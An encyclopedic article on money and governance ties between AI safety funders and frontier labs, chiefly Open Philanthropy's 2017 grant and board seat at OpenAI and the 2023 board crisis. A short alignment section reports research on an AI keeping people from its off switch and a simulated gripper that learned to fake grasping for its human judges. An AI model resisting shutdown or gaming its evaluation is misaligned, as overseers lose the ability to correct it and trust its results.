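# Funding and Governance Ties Between AI Safety Philanthropists and Frontier AI Labs

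## The funders, the labs and the kinds of tie between them

Safety funders are donors and foundations that give money mainly to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Since the early 2010s, safety funders have given money to the labs and bought shares in them. People close to the funders have sat on the labs' governing bodies, and researchers once supported by charitable grants have taken jobs at the labs. In the best-known case, Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grant-making organisation, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI together with a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director.

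### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, have supplied more of this money than anyone else. They launched their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and, according to the Observer, chose not to build a traditional grant-making operation around it. Instead, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a project to find overlooked opportunities for giving. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

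The organisation's staff still investigate and recommend grants, as they did before it was renamed, and the couple's money, most of it in Good Ventures and similar charitable accounts, still pays for them. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given away over $4 billion with its help by the time of the renaming, and said it changed its name because it wanted to serve many more donors. Only part of that sum went to AI. The largest share went to global health, according to Forbes India, which traces the couple's early interest in AI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

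Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa. He co-founded two organisations that work on catastrophic risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile, *Jaan Tallinn*, also lists him as a former DeepMind investor and director.

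Much of Tallinn's giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors judges them, and donors then fund the grants the assessors recommend. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, routed through another charity. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, up from an earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. It lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source of many of its grants.

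### The labs

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a private company. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. It is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has no outside shareholders.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, a form of organisation in which nobody can hold shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled, to pay for larger research and deployment efforts. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced this one in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.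 When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* dates the other unusual part of its structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to 2023. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and the company remained a public benefit corporation.

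### Alignment, on paper and in experiments

Much of the research that safety funders pay for concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers choose a measure of success and adjust a modern system until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult because a system can score well in ways that its developers never wanted.

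Theoretical alignment work uses mathematics and argument rather than experiments on trained models. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used this approach to analyse the shutdown problem. If a machine always takes the action with the highest expected score, and expects 10 points for carrying on working and none for being switched off, it does better by keeping people away from the switch. If its designers also award it 10 points for being off, it no longer has a reason to resist, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either, and may let it break.

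Empirical safety research involves running experiments on trained machine-learning models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained one model to predict the answers, then trained the robot to get high scores from that model. About 900 comparisons were enough. The same experiments also produced a failure, in which a simulated gripper that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

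Work on the shutdown problem needs little beyond researchers' time, but experiments need models to test and computers to run them on, and the labs have the largest of both. Anthropic has argued further that it needs to build frontier models to do effective safety research, which is also an argument for a safety-minded company to exist.

### Five kinds of tie

A grant is a gift that gives the funder no ownership, share of later profits or vote, and Forbes India notes that neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation holds a stake in OpenAI. A funder can still attach conditions. The terms of Elon Musk's 2015 gift for a programme of AI safety research, for example, spread the spending evenly over three years, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). A general support grant leaves the recipient free to spend the money on any of its work, so the funder's influence comes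 mostly from the recipient's hope of another grant.

Shares give their owner a claim on a company's profits and, if the company is sold or wound up, on whatever remains after it has paid its debts. They often carry votes too. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only the stockholders of an ordinary corporation have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors. But a company can issue several classes of share with different rights to money and votes. DT Next reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold a special class that gives them 50.1% of the votes. An outside investor can therefore own a very valuable stake in the company and have almost no say in how it is run.

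A director has a vote on the board, which selects and oversees the chief executive, and access to a good deal of confidential information. One director among seven or nine can argue and ask questions but cannot decide anything alone. A funder may negotiate for a seat and propose who fills it, but American directors owe their legal duties to the organisation on whose board they sit, not to the funder. They must inform themselves and decide prudently (the duty of care), and put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever proposed them (the duty of loyalty). A foundation officer who learns something in confidence at a lab's board meeting is therefore not free to share it with the foundation. If the board votes on a contract with the foundation, the officer would normally declare the conflict and abstain.

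An organisation's legal form determines what loyalty to it requires. Directors of an ordinary company answer to its stockholders and often receive part of their pay in shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its stated purpose, although Anthropic concedes that the form makes them directly accountable only to stockholders. A non-profit has no stockholders. Its directors must serve its mission, and state attorneys general can enforce that duty, which is why OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its 2025 restructuring.

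A trustee at Anthropic is one step further removed from the company's decisions than a director. The trustees hold a special class of shares, used mainly to elect directors. They do not vote on the company's business themselves, though the company must give them advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped the company design the arrangement, describes the financial claim attached to these shares as very small. Unlike most trusts, which exist to benefit particular people, this one exists to serve the purpose stated in Anthropic's charter. The trustees must use their powers for that purpose, whatever their other employers or funders might prefer.

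A funder gains no legal rights over a lab when a researcher leaves an institute it funds to work there. Anything the funder does gain comes from shared views and personal acquaintance. One person can also advise a funder while working at a lab. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2015 and still held that role in 2017 while working as a researcher at OpenAI.

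### The field in 2015 and early 2016

In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work then called AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). FHI worked mostly on broad questions of strategy, and MIRI on a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

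The labs had barely begun safety research, even by the end of 2016. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, while MIRI had seven research fellows. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of between 0.5 and 1.5.

These rough numbers leave out mainstream computer science that may have been relevant, and they assume a flat cost of $300,000 for each researcher in industry. A poorly paid researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI would therefore appear to cost about ten times as much without doing any more work. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016, so the growth in spending probably overstates the growth in research.

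A few rich individuals, including Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel, paid for much of the work outside the labs. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* suggests that Thiel's gifts ended before 2016. Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, named AI risk a priority in March 2015 and began giving on a larger scale the following year.

Musk made the biggest single commitment of the period. In January 2015, after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, he pledged $10 million for a worldwide research programme that FLI would run, with most of the money going to technical work (CSER, 2015). FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications with Amodei's help and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded, so the organisation added $1,186,000. Musk therefore provided roughly five-sixths of the round's funding. *New International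 Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that about $7 million went to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants.

The winners ranged from a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values to a study of human control over autonomous weapons. GiveWell found deep learning somewhat under-represented and suspected that small budgets and a laborious application had put off some leading institutions. It also disclosed relationships among the people involved. MIRI, for instance, had submitted two proposals, and its former executive director now worked at GiveWell. Since universities pass on grant money slowly, AI Impacts assumed that the teams spent nothing until 2016.

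The effect of a grant, investment or appointment depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy's addition of $1,186,000 to Musk's money is an example. Musk's contribution to the round had a fixed ceiling, so GiveWell thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects without the grant, but fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere. If projects worth a third of the grant would have done so, the grant made possible about $790,000 of research that would not otherwise have happened and freed about $395,000 of other funders' money. Judging the grant would also require knowing how those funders used the freed money, which nobody recorded. The same problem applies to investments and board appointments. An investor who buys shares in a lab may only have replaced another buyer, and a director's influence depends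 on who would have had the seat instead.

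## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years as general support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023), an investigation based on tax filings, reports that the money arrived in three $10 million gifts, in 2017, 2018 and 2019, through a non-profit that Moskovitz controlled.

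OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat instead. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to the lab's leaders, and consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy on board but would not have minded if it had declined. The participant added that young companies often give board seats to their major early investors. If that recollection is right, OpenAI's reason for giving up the seat was not a desperate need for money.

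Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the $30 million as general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety research. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI, so much of the grant was likely to pay for making AI more capable. Restricting the grant to safety research would have committed the money to the work Open Philanthropy cared about most, although OpenAI could have offset part of it by spending less of its own money on safety. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

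### Why a lab, and why OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation outside universities and government that was explicitly working towards transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The organisation also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Vicarious, another AI company, might also have fitted it, but it published much less about its research, and Open Philanthropy did not know enough to be confident.

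Such labs mattered, on this argument, because if industry kept gaining ground on universities, safety researchers would find it hard to do good technical work without a lab that welcomed it. A leading lab that took the risks seriously would also make the subject more respectable elsewhere. And if transformative AI began to look close, the labs would help shape the policy debate.

Open Philanthropy concluded that close involvement with a lab was probably one of its best ways to increase the amount of safety research. Some of the additional research would happen inside the lab. The rest would come from the field's higher standing and better career prospects, since researchers drawn to safety would have somewhere prestigious to work.

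Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to help its own staff learn more about AI research and about which grants were likely to reduce risk, and get to know leading researchers. OpenAI was especially convenient for this because both organisations had their offices in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it.

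As a director, Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for high-quality basic research, intensive analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research, as long as there was promising alignment work to do. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups already focused on AI risk, such as FHI, another of its grantees.

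### Why so much

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It said its full thinking would be too difficult to explain, but it gave several reasons, most of them about timing. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, work on its risks would be disproportionately important. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence over events than groups that studied the risks without building advanced systems.

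Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away. A grant for one line of research is useful only if that line turns out to matter, whereas a close relationship with a leading lab might be useful in many situations. It was generally willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy put no numbers on this reasoning, but hypothetical ones show how it works. Suppose that transformative AI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 20 years, that OpenAI then has a one-in-two chance of being among the labs that decide how it goes, and that Karnofsky's involvement has a one-in-ten chance of improving what OpenAI does. The chance of all three is one in 200, so success would have to be worth $6 billion for a $30 million grant to break even. A funder who believes that AI could kill everyone will value success at much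 more than that. Stakes that large make the reasoning appealing, but they also weaken it, because they can justify almost any grant with a small chance of working. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the partnership would do harm.

Open Philanthropy promised to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, when it would consider a renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how closely OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant force for reducing risk, whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly moving it in that direction, or both.

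These questions left much room for a favourable answer. OpenAI could disappoint on safety and still qualify for renewal if Karnofsky appeared to be improving the organisation. Open Philanthropy set no target that would have made failure easy to recognise, such as a number of alignment researchers or a share of OpenAI's spending.

### The disagreement over openness

OpenAI's founders launched the lab in December 2015 with an emphasis on distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed with how they described the risks. It thought wide distribution might be a good strategy, but the opposite might be too, if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents.

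The sources Open Philanthropy listed include the Slate Star Codex blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which argues that the answer depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow and AI is easy to control, many groups will have systems of roughly equal ability and time to adjust them. The main danger is then that one group keeps the technology to itself, which openness helps prevent. If AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it, there may be no time to adjust, and publishing the method would let the most careless group in the world build such a system first.

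By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view. OpenAI's founders had been franker in private. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, told Elon Musk in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange during its legal dispute with him. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) dates Sutskever's email to 2016.

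Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were therefore closer on secrecy than the lab's launch had suggested, though they may have wanted it for different reasons. Keeping methods from careless or malicious people also keeps them from competitors, and a safety funder has much less reason than a lab to welcome that. Open Philanthropy expected further disagreements because it and OpenAI's leaders had started from different assumptions. It counted this in favour of the partnership, which would give them a reason to discuss how best to reduce risk.

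### The grant in proportion

The $30 million grant was the largest single grant Open Philanthropy had made, according to *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, an essay by the blogger Ben Hoffman. One year's instalment exceeded the roughly $6.6 million that AI Impacts estimated the whole field spent on AI safety in 2016. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason* puts the fortune of Moskovitz, one of the grant's funders, at about $14.3 billion at the end of 2017, so the full grant was roughly 0.2% of his wealth.

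Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017. This was one-eighth of the OpenAI grant. MIRI's 2016 grant had been only $500,000. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and in 2016 it had also worried that a larger grant might signal a stronger endorsement than it wanted to give.

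Open Philanthropy aimed for its 2017 grant to MIRI to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. It was often hesitant to provide so much of an organisation's income, and it cited OpenAI's other funding as one reason it was comfortable making the larger grant to OpenAI.

In 2017, most people would have estimated OpenAI's other funding from the $1 billion that its founders said donors had committed. Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to "avoid sounding hopeless" and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes the $1 billion as his own pledge.

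Donors gave far less than the announced $1 billion. TechCrunch found in the tax filings that the non-profit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021. OpenAI (2024) gives a similar total of $137 million in cash in a post about its corporate structure. OpenAI also received discounts and credits for computing, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of either cash total, compared with 3% of the announced $1 billion.

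Musk's own contribution is harder to establish, mainly because he has given several figures. In 2023 he claimed about $100 million, and two months later about $50 million. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him and calculated that he was unlikely to have given more than $57.4 million. OpenAI put the sum at less than $45 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified in April 2026 to having contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms". That is the best available estimate, because it is consistent with OpenAI's figure even though he and OpenAI were opponents in court. Open Philanthropy's grant was almost four-fifths of that amount.

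Few other known donors gave nearly as much. Altman testified at the same trial that he had given more than $20 million in cash, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. TechCrunch traced about $6 million to the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It also found $30 million from a fund that pools donors' money and does not name them. That money may have come from another donor who gave as much as Open Philanthropy, or from someone already known to have given to OpenAI.

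The instalments also arrived when OpenAI needed cash. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman said that the lab was running "on a shoestring". The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that OpenAI sought $100 million in 2018 and raised slightly less than $50 million, and it lists Good Ventures among the main donors. The $10 million instalment that year was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised.

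OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $7.9 million in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018. A single instalment of the grant would have paid all of the 2017 bill or about a third of the 2018 bill. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 staff, Sutskever wanted to increase its graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he estimated that the equipment would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. Two instalments would have covered that, but how much they changed OpenAI's progress depends on what other donors or investors would have paid in their place.

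### Housemates, advisers and family

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the two men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These relationships mattered to the argument for the grant because Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. It did not say how much weight it had given to their opinions. The two advisers may have been entirely right about OpenAI, but they had reasons to want the grant whether or not they were right, since their employer would receive the money and a friend who shared their concerns would sit on its board.

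A conflict of this kind can distort a decision even when everyone acts in good faith. Karnofsky could hear about OpenAI at home from people he trusted, while DeepMind was in London. A grant-maker in that position will tend to feel surer of the lab he knows, even if the other would be an equally good partner. The commitment of Karnofsky's friends to safety was also weak evidence about OpenAI as a whole, because the people who set the lab's budget and strategy could have cared much less about the risks than Amodei and Christiano did.

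The conflict of interest would continue after the grant was paid, because Karnofsky would be overseeing safety at a lab where two of his housemates did research. If the partnership went badly, an honest review might require him to tell them, including his future brother-in-law, that their employer no longer deserved support. Doing so would also mean admitting his own mistake.

Open Philanthropy could hardly have avoided every tie, because the field was tiny and few knowledgeable people had no friends at a lab. Amodei and Christiano could tell it things about OpenAI that an outsider would have struggled to learn. Open Philanthropy saw the informal relationships as an advantage because they would make it easier for the two organisations to talk. Its staff had at least consulted other labs and safety groups before deciding.

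Open Philanthropy's disclosure of the ties allowed readers to discount its judgement but did not correct any bias in it. Open Philanthropy named no independent assessor and mentioned no step that took Karnofsky out of the decision. Asking an outside reviewer with no friends at either lab to compare OpenAI with DeepMind would have been a cheap safeguard for a grant of this size.

### The objections of 2017

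*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than money for its board seat. Some people thought the seat was a bargain because the grant was only 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment. Hoffman reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public endorsement of its work as a safety project.

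Hoffman thought this price was high because he believed OpenAI was dangerous. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he recalled that the people who first warned about superintelligent AI had wanted researchers to work on aligning it before rushing to make AI more powerful. He argued that if anything could be done about the risk now, OpenAI was making it worse.

One reader questioned Hoffman's premise about the money. OpenAI's donors had pledged a billion dollars, but OpenAI did not necessarily have anything like that amount in the bank, so $30 million could be a significant share of what it could spend. The reader added that the grant might be a three-year trial, with more money to follow if the collaboration proved useful. Hoffman found the point about the pledges plausible. But he replied that a grant large enough to matter would help expand an organisation that increased the risk, and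 that Open Philanthropy could learn about safety research by funding some of its own.

The tax filings later showed that the reader was right about the pledges. Hoffman's first inference therefore fails, because a donor who supplies more than a fifth of an organisation's cash has given it something substantial besides a good name. His fallback argument still stands, but it also assumes that OpenAI's research was making the world less safe and that the grant allowed more of it. Anyone who thinks a safety-minded lab at the frontier is better than none will reject the first assumption.

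Other commenters doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted. One commenter could not think of anybody who had come to trust OpenAI on safety because of the grant. Hoffman answered that he was worried about people who would arrive a year later. He said a newcomer deciding where to give money would see OpenAI among the grantees of Open Philanthropy's AI safety programme and take that as a recommendation. If MIRI and the other safety groups also depended on Open Philanthropy and had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would assume that they all agreed.

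Open Philanthropy's own reasoning gives Hoffman some support. It had kept MIRI's 2016 grant small partly to avoid signalling too strong an endorsement, and it hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable. It clearly believed that people draw conclusions from whom it funds. This does not show that OpenAI sought the grant for that reason, and the commenters were right that Hoffman had no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives.

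A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat without a donation, and accepted one only so that it could refuse seats to everyone else. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found no other organisation able to use it. The commenter later said they had made up these explanations and had no inside information. Hoffman thought the first was mostly true and compatible with his own account. He rejected the second because it contradicted Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant, which rested on the partnership. He was struck that so many of the charitable explanations required Open Philanthropy to have misled the public about its reasons.

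Aceso Under Glass also objected that Hoffman treated support for one organisation as a slight to the others and looked only at status. Hoffman partly conceded the point, saying he would not have suspected a hidden downside if Karnofsky had only given OpenAI advice at its request. A donation and a board seat looked to him much more like an exchange. Another commenter broadly accepted Hoffman's description of the grant's social effects but was unsure whether they were bad, since endorsing a more conventional research group might help people take AI safety seriously.

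In *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman wrote that GiveWell had started by picking the best existing charities, then begun to design new programmes with the organisations it funded. With OpenAI, he said, Open Philanthropy was trying to take control of an organisation's work without any specific plan. He thought that anyone who asked for that much responsibility should have results to show. GiveWell had mostly measured its success by the attention it received and the money donors gave on its advice, which showed how far people trusted it rather than how much good it had done.

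Karnofsky would have one vote on the board and had said what he intended to argue for, so the charge that Open Philanthropy was trying to take control is exaggerated. Hoffman's complaint about results is harder to answer. Open Philanthropy had never overseen an AI lab, and it planned to judge for itself whether its involvement had made OpenAI safer, which meant judging the work of Karnofsky, its own chief executive.

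## The OpenAI board seat from 2017 to the 2023 crisis

Karnofsky joined a board of about six. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs its membership from tax filings and archived web pages. The filings show that the members at the end of 2017 were Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer. There is no public record of how Karnofsky voted.

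One of the few descriptions of Karnofsky's work on the board comes from the forum participant who recalled Altman's relaxed attitude to the grant. The participant was unsure what they could legally share, and wrote only that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. They added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes.

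### The board during Karnofsky's tenure

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said his departure would prevent a future conflict of interest as Tesla, his car company, became more focused on AI. Brockman described a quarrel when he testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to KTVU, he said Musk had pushed to fold the lab into Tesla, then told OpenAI's staff that he saw no hope for the lab and that catching up mattered more than safety.

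After Musk left, the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, the only one who had not co-founded the lab. If the board decided by simple majority, a motion needed three of the four votes, so Karnofsky and one ally could block anything. He held that much formal power for only a few weeks and never regained it. LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman joined in March, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, in April, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, in November. By March 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors. Tallinn, another safety funder, was among the new donors OpenAI welcomed when it announced Musk's exit.

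In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short set of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The directors could already dismiss the chief executive. The charter gave them a published standard to judge him by, although a duty to all of humanity is broad enough to justify almost any decision. Karnofsky had planned to argue for caution of this kind, but no public evidence shows whether he wrote or changed any of the text.

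OpenAI changed more in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors a capped share of future profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that. Investors who supply so much capital usually get some control, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, but OpenAI's non-profit board kept all of it. The board could still replace the chief executive and decide whether the business was serving the mission.

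Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021. A controlling board would normally vote on creating a subsidiary and on accepting a $1 billion investment, so Karnofsky probably took part in both 2019 decisions. His arguments and votes remain confidential.

Microsoft's money also reduced whatever influence Open Philanthropy had as a donor. Microsoft's first investment was 33 times the whole grant. Open Philanthropy paid its last $10 million instalment in the same year, after which it had no further payment to withhold. Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three-year grant ended, but a reader of Loeber's essay noted that the agreement over the seat had covered only those three years, so Open Philanthropy no longer had a right to it.

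### Karnofsky's departure and Toner's arrival

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who was by then married to Karnofsky. As a member of OpenAI's board, Karnofsky could see its confidential plans while his wife was building a competitor. Recusing himself from votes about Anthropic would not have resolved the conflict of interest, because almost anything a lab's board discusses, from research to hiring, would be useful to a rival.

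Karnofsky resigned, citing the potential conflict. Loeber found no announcement or exact date for the resignation, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November 2021. He therefore seems to have remained a director for some months after Anthropic was founded. No public record shows whether he avoided particular meetings or subjects during that time.

OpenAI was not always strict about such conflicts. Shivon Zilis, who worked at Musk's company Neuralink, was a director from about 2020. Brockman testified that she had not disclosed her relationship with Musk, and that he learned of it from news reports after she gave birth to twins. Some directors wanted her to leave, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them to keep her. She left in 2023, when Musk was starting his own AI company.

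OpenAI announced Helen Toner's appointment to the board on 8 September 2021. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grant-makers (OpenAI, 2021). Open Philanthropy had also funded CSET's creation with a grant of $55 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*. How OpenAI came to choose her is not well documented, because its announcement did not name anyone who had proposed her or mention Karnofsky.

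Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner, partly because she had worked for him and partly because Open Philanthropy's seat appeared to be permanent. The three-year limit undermines the second reason. Wikipedia states as fact that Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him, but it dates the invitation to late 2021, even though OpenAI had announced her appointment by early September of that year. Karnofsky may well have recommended her, but he could not have appointed her alone.

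McCauley also had links to effective altruism. LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people, lists her as a board member of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, places her on the charity's UK board. She and Toner sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that, according to Loeber, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

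None of this shows that a safety funder put McCauley on OpenAI's board. The Astral Codex Ten blogger, who follows effective altruism closely, wrote that he was not sure how she got her seat (quoted in *Tasha McCauley*).

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had nine directors after Karnofsky left. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, all departed between January and July 2023, and the remaining directors did not replace them. A reader of Loeber's essay, citing press reports, attributed the vacancies to a stalemate over candidates. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. The last four now formed a majority, which they would not have had on the nine-member board. Loeber thought Altman's dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed.

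Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He confided in Toner, then discussed his concerns with all three directors who did not work at OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, he testified that they asked him for evidence and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

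Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

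On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in Futurism's coverage of the trial. Semafor could not establish at the time whether the vote was unanimous. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reported that all three outside directors had sided with Sutskever.

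Brockman quit in solidarity. The board made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her over the weekend with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, while negotiating over Altman's possible return. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft offered the two men a new research division to run. By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if it refused.

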